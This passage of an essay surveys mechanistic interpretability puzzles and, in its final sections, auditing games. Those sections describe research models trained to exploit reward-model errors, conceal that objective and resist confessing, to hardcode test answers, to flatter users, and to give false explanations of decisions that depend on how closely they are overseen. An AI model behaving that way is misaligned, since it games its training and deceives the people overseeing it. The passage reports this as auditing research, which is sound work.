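Because ReLU(a − b) equals max(a, b) − b, these two neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. The other three build on them. This table shows what all five would contain, with the weights rounded to whole numbers, as the network reads 3, 7, 5 and 2:

| Neuron | What it contains | After 3 | After 7 | After 5 | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
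| 2 | Largest number before the latest | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the number one place back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the number two places back | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In the last column, neuron 1 leaves out the 7, and its value is 2 lower than neuron 7's. Leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, here from 7 to 5, while leaving out any other number has no effect. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. Its researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

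That network has 22 hidden neurons, though, and the trained one has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade design. Most of the 11 neurons without an explanation have dense connections to the others, so nobody can isolate them in the same way. Even for the five in the table, the weights are only close to whole numbers, and ARC has not worked out how the small errors add up. Someone who knows that a network computes the second-largest number will look for running maxima, and this network does contain them. But the same knowledge led to a better algorithm than the one the network learned, and it did not help explain the other 11 neurons.

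### Attempts by readers, and later work

ARC invited others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and several readers posted partial explanations. One fitted a formula to what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network:

signal ≈ a(δ) × largest number so far + b(δ) × second-largest so far

Here δ is the number of steps since the largest number appeared, and the second-largest counts as zero if it is negative. The fit has an R² of 0.992 overall and about 0.95 for some subsets of the data. For neurons 1, 6 and 7 this agrees with ARC's account, because ignoring a number matters only if it was the largest, so whether it matters depends on when the largest appeared. The main addition to ARC's account is neuron 8. The reader had not fully worked out how the weights produce this pattern, or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

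Martin Keane described the network as a whole. The 16 activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. The spiral has nearly the same shape whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first, and a shift about a quarter as large separates the two cases. ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then found that the set of active neurons is fairly stable once a large number has arrived, so an analyst can combine the remaining steps into one matrix for each pair of positions.

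That calculation uses only the two largest numbers. According to another comment, the network becomes 100% accurate when the other eight are set to zero. Its mistakes on ordinary lists must then come from those eight numbers, and an explanation that leaves them out can't predict the network's 95.3% accuracy.

ARC had announced no solution to the challenge, by people or by AI systems, in its posts up to late September 2026. It has made faster progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each neuron and how neurons vary together. Higher-order statistics make the estimate more precise but require more computation. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method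 beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

A random network contains no algorithm to discover, so this success doesn't carry over to AlgZoo. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to improve the method, with $100,000 in prizes, and encouraged entrants to use language models. In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers call the same problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

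### A transformer that tries every assignment

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues got further with a much larger network by asking a different question (*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, 2025). They trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a standard logic problem. A 2-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁", and the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. The network was 99.76% accurate on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

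The network seems to solve 2-SAT by trying every possible assignment. An analyst might reasonably expect it to use something like the known fast algorithm, which rewrites "x₀ or x₁" as "if x₀ is false, x₁ must be true", follows the chain of implications and looks for a contradiction. The work required by brute force doubles with each additional variable, but five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the method fits easily into a small network.

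The first layer works as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, it attends mostly to the clause's two variables, so its output there represents the whole clause. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 MLP neurons matter. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activation in any one of them is enough to make the network output "satisfiable".

Palumbo and colleagues checked each step of this explanation as well as the final answer. They translated activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and symbols back into activations. They measured how often the explanation mispredicts the network's internal state, and how often the network's answer changes when the explanation's output replaces part of the computation. They took both measurements for each step alone and for each step combined with all the earlier ones.

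They compared two versions of the explanation for the 34 neurons. In the simple version, each neuron fires if any assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. The complex version uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to reduce a neuron's activation. The error rates are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Simple version | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Mispredicts which of the 34 neurons fire | 30.9% | 18.2% |
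| Changes the network's answer when it replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, without boosting the activations | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple version reproduces the answers better even though it predicts the neurons less accurately, so testing only the answers would have favored the less accurate account of the mechanism. The low figures in the second row also depend on the researchers setting a neuron's activation to 2 whenever the explanation predicted that it would fire, although they counted anything above 0.5 as firing. Without this boost, both versions did much worse, so how strongly the neurons fire must matter in ways that neither version captures.

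Palumbo and colleagues applied the same tests to Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition. The Fourier explanation passed when they treated two internal values as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the explanation of the second step, multiplication, failed completely. The Clock and Pizza accounts differ on this step.

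### Other ways to judge a solution

The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, began publishing small networks as monthly puzzles in 2026. As in AlgZoo, solvers know the task but not the algorithm. The April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), has two attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy. One has a single layer and reads digits from 0 to 9. The other has two layers and reads numbers up to 99 as separate tens and ones digits, which it must somehow combine first. The other puzzle on the lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* page before the summer break has a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

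The lab asks solvers to submit a notebook with clear reasoning and labelled plots, and sets no numerical target. This makes the puzzles good training, and it also means solvers can submit persuasive but incomplete explanations, like those the first two teams gave of the S5 networks.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test that still produces readable output. Its program converts a small recurrent network into a finite-state machine, which moves between a limited number of states, and then into Python code. The program succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. No analyst has to guess the algorithm, but the network's hidden states must reduce to whole numbers. The method may therefore not suit the second-largest task in AlgZoo, which uses arbitrary real numbers.

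### Whether ARC's standard asks too much

Sampling is a hard method to beat for estimating the accuracy of a network this small. Running the 432-parameter network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 3 million and give its accuracy to within roughly 0.7 percentage points. An analyst who knew what every neuron does could still do worse, because adding up the effects of many small approximations is difficult. The 2-SAT explanation would also do worse than sampling. It shows that the network tries assignments instead of following implications, which is what most people would want to know, but nobody has used it to deduce the figure of 99.76%.

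Meeting the standard would not guarantee that anyone understood the network. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as big as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm would use them. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". ARC still wants people to understand the general method, and in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for the contest, it says it is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code".

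Under this standard, an explanation gets no credit for matching what the analyst expected, which is a large advantage for anyone worried about foreknowledge. The running maxima in the 432-parameter network are elegant, correct and suited to the task, so a paper about them could have looked like a solution. ARC could say how far they were from one because it had committed to producing a number. Compact proofs are similarly strict. They give worst-case guarantees, which ARC doubts can work for large networks, whereas a mechanistic estimate only has to be right on average.

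I is harder to accept ARC's view that understanding these networks fully is "practically a prerequisite" for doing the same with language models.

ARC's reason is that language models can easily do the same tasks. But a network with only 16 neurons may be harder to understand than a larger one, because each neuron has to do more of the work. ARC's handmade network is larger than the trained one and easier to understand.

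ARC's researchers acknowledge that the standard may be out of reach. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one of them writes that ARC does not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of finding structure in a network and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, writes that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

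## Puzzles in which the solver is not told the task

ARC and the Bau Lab tell solvers what each of their networks should compute. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, published two small networks without saying what they computed and challenged readers to recover the programs he had used to label the training data. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that he wanted to avoid "streetlight interpretability" by setting problems that solvers had not picked themselves. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so a method that relies on someone guessing the program may fail where people most need it.

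### An image classifier and its clue

One of the networks was a small image classifier that gave each picture of a handwritten digit the label 0 or 1. Solvers had the pictures but not the correct labels. Casper told them that the network was right on 95.58% of unseen pictures and that one sentence could describe the labeling rule. He also gave them a picture of a handwritten "1" and said it might help.

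Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this challenge in about 24 working hours. They took the layer of 200 neurons before the output and plotted each picture along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The points formed a V, with label 0 at the corner and label 1 along both arms. They also generated images that strongly activated single neurons. Some looked like a "1" and others like its photographic negative. The clue picture lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other.

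They concluded that the network gives each picture a score,

score = Σ over pixels of picture × (clue − 0.5)

and assigns label 1 if the score is very high or very low. Casper's program was worded differently. It added up the absolute differences between the pixels of the picture and the clue, and assigned label 1 if this distance was small or large. But the two rules are almost the same. Suppose that pixels run from 0 to 1 and that every pixel of the clue is exactly 0 or 1. The difference at a pixel is then the picture's value where the clue is 0, and one minus that value where the clue is 1, which gives

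distance = (number of pixels in the clue that equal 1) − 2 × score

The solvers' rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures. They then used causal scrubbing to test their explanation of the neurons, in which 48 detect the "1", 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. When they swapped activations between pictures that are equivalent under this explanation, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

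Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regretted giving the clue because one person had used it to find the rule by experimenting with the model without examining its internals. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue. He may be right, since they had already seen a possible "1" in the neurons' images, but the clue also gave them the exact template for their formula.

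### A transformer that had not learned its program

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. It received two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and again answered 0 or 1. He reused much of the code from the work on modular addition and trained the network on half of the 12,769 pairs. It was right on 98.6% of all pairs.

Solvers received a black-and-white grid of the correct labels, with a row for each x and a column for each y. Beside it was a grid of the network's labels, with a remark that the mistakes were all near curved edges. They could therefore see every correct answer, but not the program behind the answers:

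```
z = 0
if x² < 200√y:              z = z + 3
if y² < 600√x:              z = z − 2
z = z + (whole part of x^1.5) mod 8 − 5
if y < 133 − x and z < −3:  z = z + 5.5
label = 0 if z < 0, otherwise 1
```

Within a row, the label can change only where y crosses one of the three curves in the "if" lines. The remainder in the fourth line jumps around from one x to the next, so neighbouring rows can look completely different:

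| x | Remainder | Labels as y goes from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 up to 64, then 1 |
| 43 | 1 | 0 up to 62, 1 from 63 to 85, then 0 |
| 44 | 3 | 1 up to 63, 0 from 64 to 93, then 1 |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also took up this challenge. After several failed approaches, which their write-up mostly leaves out, they concluded that the network had memorized the shapes in the grid and had not learned any equations.

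They first replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over all inputs, so that attention no longer depended on the numbers. The network still gave the same label as before for 92.9% of pairs. With attention fixed, the residual stream before the MLP layer is a simple sum:

stream = constant + (a vector that depends on x) + (a vector that depends on y)

Two directions in this stream were enough to separate most of the 0s from the 1s. Each direction works as a filter with a threshold, and the network answers 1 when a pair passes both:

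a(x) + a′(y) > s AND b(x) + b′(y) > t

Here a, a′, b and b′ are lists of 113 numbers, one for each possible value of x or y. In this explanation, the MLP layer does little more than combine the two filters. The formula matched 97.9% of the labels from the network with fixed attention and 91.5% of those from the original. It therefore reproduces most of a table of 12,769 labels using 452 numbers and two thresholds.

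For causal scrubbing, they replaced the stream's other 126 directions with values from random inputs. They also swapped filter values that were on the same side of the threshold, and let a filter take any value when the other filter had already ruled out a 1. With all these swaps made at once, about 94% of the labels were unchanged.

This is good evidence that two yes-or-no conditions account for most of what the network does from the stream onward. The evidence about attention is weaker. With attention fixed, agreement was 92.9%, but the network's error rate rose from 1.4% to 7.3%, about five times as many mistakes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspected that the variation in attention was essentially noise, which the rest of the network had learned to correct for. They expected a network trained with fixed attention from the start to do almost as well.

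### Solved, with an asterisk

The solvers did not find Casper's program. They argued that nobody could recover it from the weights, because the network hadn't learned it. They did not consider this a failure of interpretability, since they wanted to know what the network was doing and doubted that the program would improve their predictions of the network's behaviour.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He agreed that the explanation deserved to win but drew a pessimistic lesson from it. The network seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby ones, "rather than developing an interesting, coherent internal algorithm." If networks usually work like this, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms like the one for modular addition. He also saw less hope for learning about a subject by studying a network trained on it, because even an excellent account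 of this network's mechanism had not revealed the rule behind its data.

The solvers are right about what an explanation of a model should explain. The network disagrees with the program on about 180 pairs, and the program alone can't predict which ones. But Casper's concern about learning from networks remains, because someone trying to discover the rule still wouldn't have it. He also pointed out that nobody had explained why the network had learned the irregular horizontal stripes very well but made its mistakes near the curves.

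### A second explanation, with the program in hand

Rick Goldstein started from this gap. By then Casper had revealed the program, and Goldstein used it throughout his analysis. He came to believe that the network did contain "an interesting, coherent internal algorithm" and that attention played a role in it.

Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, uses the row x = 40 as an example. In this row, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65. The network stores a cutoff of 64.5 for the row and compares it with y. A neuron that computes ReLU(y − 64.5) can push the output toward label 1 on the right of the cutoff, and one that computes ReLU(64.5 − y) can push it toward label 0 on the left. Goldstein sorted the strongly active neurons into families that push toward 1 across a whole row, 0 on the left, 0 on the right or 1 on the right, plus a small family that pushes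 toward 1 on the left. Combinations of these families can produce all six patterns that occur in the rows.

He kept four neurons, one from each main family, and set the other 1,020 to zero. The network still matched its original output on 98.7% of pairs. When he averaged the attention patterns of all eight heads, it matched on 92.9% of pairs, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found. Leaving head 2 intact raised this to 97.1%, and leaving heads 2 and 4 intact raised it to 98.9%. Simple classifiers could recover x from the stream after attention every time, but y only 78% of the time. He suspected that head 2 passes along a noisy version of y, which would explain why the network's cutoffs are slightly off.

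These results are striking, but he chose the four neurons deliberately, and there are about 45 billion ways to choose four from 1,024. The 98.7% figure would be more informative alongside the scores of other sets of four. The result also fits the earlier explanation, since a handful of neurons could combine two filters.

Foreknowledge more clearly shaped how he read the neurons. He drew the program's three curves over a plot of each neuron's activity, marked every row with its correct pattern, and looked for places where they lined up. He said the plots make sense to someone who knows what to look for. They did not always line up. For one neuron, he expected a list of numbers to rise but thought it looked more like a fall, and he attributed this to the network having learned that part of the curve badly. For another, two lists added up to a nearly constant value along the line x + y = 133,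 as his account implied, but he wondered whether he was overfitting. He was open about these problems, but with three curves, six row patterns and over a thousand neurons to compare, some would probably have lined up even in a network that worked differently.

To test whether his algorithm could work at all, Goldstein also set the weights of a small transformer by hand. The transformer reproduced all 12,769 correct labels, but only after he added a distinction he had overlooked until he tried to write the code. This proves that a transformer can use such an algorithm, but not that Casper's does. To compare the two, he trained a linear classifier to predict each model's answers from the stream after attention. The classifier was right 85.2% of the time for Casper's network and 75.5% for his own. Changing how his model combined x and y raised its classifier accuracy to 84.0%, but he ended the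 project slightly less confident in his explanation than when he began.

### Where the two explanations conflict

| Question | Heimersheim and Hobbhahn | Goldstein | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the label? | Two filters, joined by AND | A pattern for each row, with cutoffs for y | For most kinds of row |
| Does attention matter? | Its variation is mostly noise | Two heads bring in information about y | Not as stated |
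| Did the network learn the program's curves? | No, it stored the shapes | Roughly, through lists that rise or fall with x and y | Partly |

The filters and the cutoffs can be the same thing. We can rewrite the condition a(x) + a′(y) > s as a′(y) > s − a(x). If a′ rises steadily with y, then y has to be above a cutoff that depends on x. If b′ falls steadily, the other filter requires y to be below a second cutoff. Joining the two filters with AND gives label 1 between the cutoffs, as in row 43. If one cutoff lies outside the grid, the label changes only once along the row, as in row 40.

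Row 44 is different because it has 1s at both ends and 0s in the middle, a pattern that Goldstein's families of neurons can produce but two steadily rising or falling filters joined by AND cannot. The real lists are jagged, however, so the filters might still reproduce some of these rows. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also got better causal scrubbing results when they left a third direction intact, which may act as another filter. An analyst could test this by checking whether the two-filter formula makes most of its mistakes in rows like 44.

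Goldstein's figures are evidence that variation in attention matters in the trained network, because two heads account for most of the damage from averaging all eight. But the network may merely have adjusted to noise. If later weights had adjusted to the particular noise from heads 2 and 4, averaging those heads would do the same damage. Training a new network with fixed attention would test this more directly. If it reached about 98.6%, the task would not need variable attention, though Casper's network might still have come to depend on it.

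The disagreement over whether the network memorised its task is partly about words. In both explanations, the network stores separate numbers for each row instead of raising x to the power 1.5 or taking a remainder. It was trained on about 56 labelled examples per row, enough to learn the row's pattern and roughly where the label changes. This probably also explains the mistakes Casper asked about, because the network has to estimate where each cutoff falls between two training examples. Goldstein found more mistakes in rows with two label changes than in rows with one, and none in rows with a single label, which have no cutoff. He later suggested that a network could follow a coherent algorithm for the rows and still use interpolation to place the cutoffs. He proposed training the network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether its jagged lists became smooth.

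Causal scrubbing, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used it, can't choose between the explanations. They started from the values in the stream, so their 94% doesn't depend on how x and y produce those values. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, which tested the method on small computations with known answers, gives a simple example. A computation that checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁ gets a perfect score under the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁, because the two checks always give the same result for positive numbers. The method did better when hypotheses specified the intermediate steps. For a computation that added four digits in a certain order, it gave worse scores to hypotheses that got the order wrong. A fair comparison would therefore require each explanation to state what the network computes before the final filters or votes, and would test both with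 the same swaps.

### A network from under a burial mound

In February 2025 Jane Street, a trading firm, published a much larger network, along with a story that it had been found beneath a neolithic burial mound. The firm didn't say what the network computed. It gave one example, in which the input "vegetable dog" produced the output 0, and suggested that solvers start with the last two layers.

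A university student named Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that someone had designed the network by hand. He could work out the last two layers directly. They compare 16 incoming numbers with 16 stored ones. For an incoming number v and a stored number t, they compute

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

This equals 1 if v equals t and 0 if v is any other whole number. If v is t + 2, for example, it gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if every number matches.

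Alex had to find an input that would produce the 16 stored numbers, but the thousands of layers before the comparison were too complicated to trace by hand. He converted the whole network into equations and ran a solver on them, but it didn't finish. He then merged neurons that only passed a value along or that received identical inputs, which reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he worked out the range of values each neuron could take and rewrote the problem for a SAT solver, a program for logic problems like 2-SAT. In a day it reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, then made no further progress.

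Alex's simplifications were sound, but after many days he still didn't know what the network computed, so he considered how someone would design such a puzzle. He reasoned that random weights would probably have been easy for a solver, and that the designer must have wanted people to succeed eventually. That suggested a well-known function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical cycles, and when Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks, he learned that nearly all of them did. He ran some text through the network, checked the numbers that reached its final comparison against the results of several hash functions, and found that only MD5 matched.

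The clue from the layer widths was fairly loose. Another solver counted 64 repeated sections in the network, which matches the 64 steps of MD5. That solver had identified additions, shifts and other operations inside the sections, but spent about five days trying to reverse the algorithm before describing it to ChatGPT, which suggested MD5.

The test was much stronger evidence than the clue. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so an unrelated function would have about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of matching it on a given text. Each answer from Casper's transformer is a single bit, and quite different explanations can match the network's answers more than 90% of the time.

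### Recognising an algorithm and reading it off

Alex worked out the comparison at the end of the network from the weights, but he identified MD5 by recognising it. He had a list of known algorithms, a reason to think the designer had used one of them, and a test that could rule out the wrong ones. When he recognised MD5, he couldn't have said which neurons performed which part of the calculation.

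He found that out afterwards, by comparing the network with MD5. He had noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and hoped to use this fault to work backwards from the stored numbers. To trace it, he ran an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable, and searched the network for neurons with the same values. The fault was in the first seven layers, which store the length of the input in bits. A length of 384 should take up two bytes, 128 and 1, because 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, but the network put 384 into a single position meant for numbers up to 255.

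Alex reported this fault to Jane Street and learned that it was an accident. Someone who had recognised MD5 and stopped there would have wrongly predicted the network's behaviour on long inputs, and so would its designers. Reading the network corrected the mistake, but Alex could read it only because he already knew which variables to look for.

The fault didn't help him reverse the hash, but the designers had chosen a phrase of two ordinary English words, so he could try pairs of words until one gave the right hash. He had tried this earlier with the 10,000 most common words and failed. A longer list gave him the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

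*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), written after Jane Street had published Alex's story, makes the same puzzle look easy. Its program reads the stored numbers, treats them as an MD5 hash and finds the phrase in about 1.2 seconds, on the first try from a list based on Sutton's essay. The write-up says that the 2,719 layers before the comparison "were never needed", which is true only for someone who already knows that they compute MD5. A reader who saw only this version would have little idea how hard that was to discover.

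It helped Alex most to ask what a puzzle-maker would have chosen, but that question doesn't apply to a network whose algorithm comes from training. Casper's transformer had learned only to approximate the results of his program, so even a perfect guess at the program would have given solvers the wrong mechanism for the network.

A designer's intentions are also less useful when the hidden behaviour is arbitrary. In *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Acelas set a puzzle in which a transformer follows one rule on more than 99.999% of inputs but departs from it on five secret patterns. Solvers have to find these patterns without running the model on large batches of inputs. Jane Street tried something similar with language models in 2026. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully worked out the hidden trigger and behaviour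 of one of the three main models, and nobody did so for the other two.

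## Auditing games with language models

Jane Street's puzzle with the hidden triggers is an auditing game. In these games, a red team trains a language model to have a hidden property, and a blue team tries to discover it. The red team knows the answer, so it can grade the blue team's report. The blue team usually has to identify the model's behaviour or goal, and can win without explaining how the weights produce it.

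### A model that exploits its grader

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game about a chatbot that exploits errors in those scores. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

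The model also exploited errors that the red team had described to it but never trained it to exploit. The 52 habits have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them all highly, so the red team was confident that the model's objective was to get a high score. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

Four blue teams investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it. An information barrier kept them from learning how the red team had trained it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and the fourth could only send it messages. After a period of open-ended investigation, the red team told all four teams about one of the 52 habits and asked for its root cause and for other bad habits with the same cause.

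Of the four teams, only the three with access to the model's weights and training data gave the correct answer. The teams chatted with the model and listed its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the beginning of an answer for it, phrased as private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. The breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors. A team could then read the full list in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

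Anthropic concludes that access to the training data was crucial. The result alone can't show this, since the losing team had neither the data nor the weights. The winning teams' method is better evidence, because they used the training documents to find the answer. But Anthropic also warns that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's fault, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

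### What the sparse autoencoder added

The fastest team found the documents after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One feature responded strongly to training text about errors in reward models.

Anthropic's researchers first thought that this method had extracted knowledge the model was concealing. They then gave the same sentence to an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents equally well. The autoencoder was therefore unnecessary for this step. The sentence itself led to the documents, and anyone who knew that the model had a hidden fault might have thought of trying it.

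The autoencoder did better in a second comparison. Suppose an auditor has noticed the chocolate omelette and wants to know why the model suggested it. A semantic search using the recipe as the query returns more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking and some about errors in reward models. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and established that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is an advantage over searching the data, although the researchers already knew which features would be suspicious. They say their work doesn't settle whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

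People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI investigator can start afresh each time. The investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their techniques on it.

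### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI investigator to compare auditing tools on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then received stronger training against confessing.

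The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end it made ten guesses, and a second AI that knew the behaviour checked whether any was right. Each configuration had 896 attempts, 16 per model.

The black-box tools didn't use the model's internals. Three of them changed how the investigator prompted the model. Text completion gave the model raw text to continue, outside any conversation. User sampling had it write the user's side of a conversation, and prefilling fixed the first words of its answer. Each also had a batch version, in which another AI wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all. A fourth tool supplied reports from Petri, a program that tests models in simulated conversations.

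The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which translates activations in the middle of the network into likely next words), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering (which adds a chosen direction to the activations).

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
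| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped on one of the four kinds of model. The table compares their average with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
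| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Which tool worked best also depended on how the red team planted the behaviour. On the models trained on documents, batch text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts. This makes sense, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well write another when given raw text to continue. On the models trained on conversations and then trained more strongly not to confess, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone.

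Some clear successes are not visible in the averages. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because seeing features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and batch prefilling and batch text completion raised it to 15.

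### The tool-to-agent gap

Full audits were expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a cheaper test while developing the tools. They gave another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a description of the true behaviour and one piece of a tool's output, and asked whether the output revealed the behaviour or pointed to the right area clearly enough for an auditor to follow up. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

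The gap comes close to directly measuring what foreknowledge adds. Both AIs receive output from the same tools and models, but only the judge knows the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the judge is a more capable model and the investigator has to do more, including deciding when to use the tool. In another of the researchers' tests, which falls between these two, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a tool's output all at once, without the answer, and made ten guesses. This removes the decisions about using the tool, but the model still has to work out what the output means.

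One of the three reasons the researchers found for the gap was that investigators underused good tools. In two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. Investigators who could prefill the model's response often made it begin with words it would probably have produced anyway.

Second, unreliable output led investigators away from questions they would otherwise have asked. Those with Petri reports questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. They identified a model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified a model devoted to animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering towards honesty made models confess falsely to faults, and investigators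 pursued these confessions.

The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected results. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which are plainly relevant to anyone who knows what the model did, but investigators who didn't know asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports directly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

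Only the third reason is purely about foreknowledge, but knowing the answer would help with all three. An investigator who knew the behaviour could choose better prompts and ignore the false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that an investigator has to sort the autoencoder's long lists of features "without prior knowledge of what to look for".

In some demonstrations of interpretability tools, the researcher already knows the hidden objective, as the judge of an auditing game does. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports planting three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers ranked features by how well they distinguished text involving the objective from control text, and the right feature came first in all six runs. This shows that the models have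 such features and that the method can isolate them. But an auditor who had never heard of the dessert would not have known which texts to compare.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

An investigator with a white-box tool can usually also question the model, so the tool may get credit for an answer that questioning alone would have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. They trained 720 small language models to control for it.

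Each model answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Its hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. For instance, a model might decide whether to break a safety policy by checking the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. A false explanation would instead cite the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request, and how far the model trusted the user.

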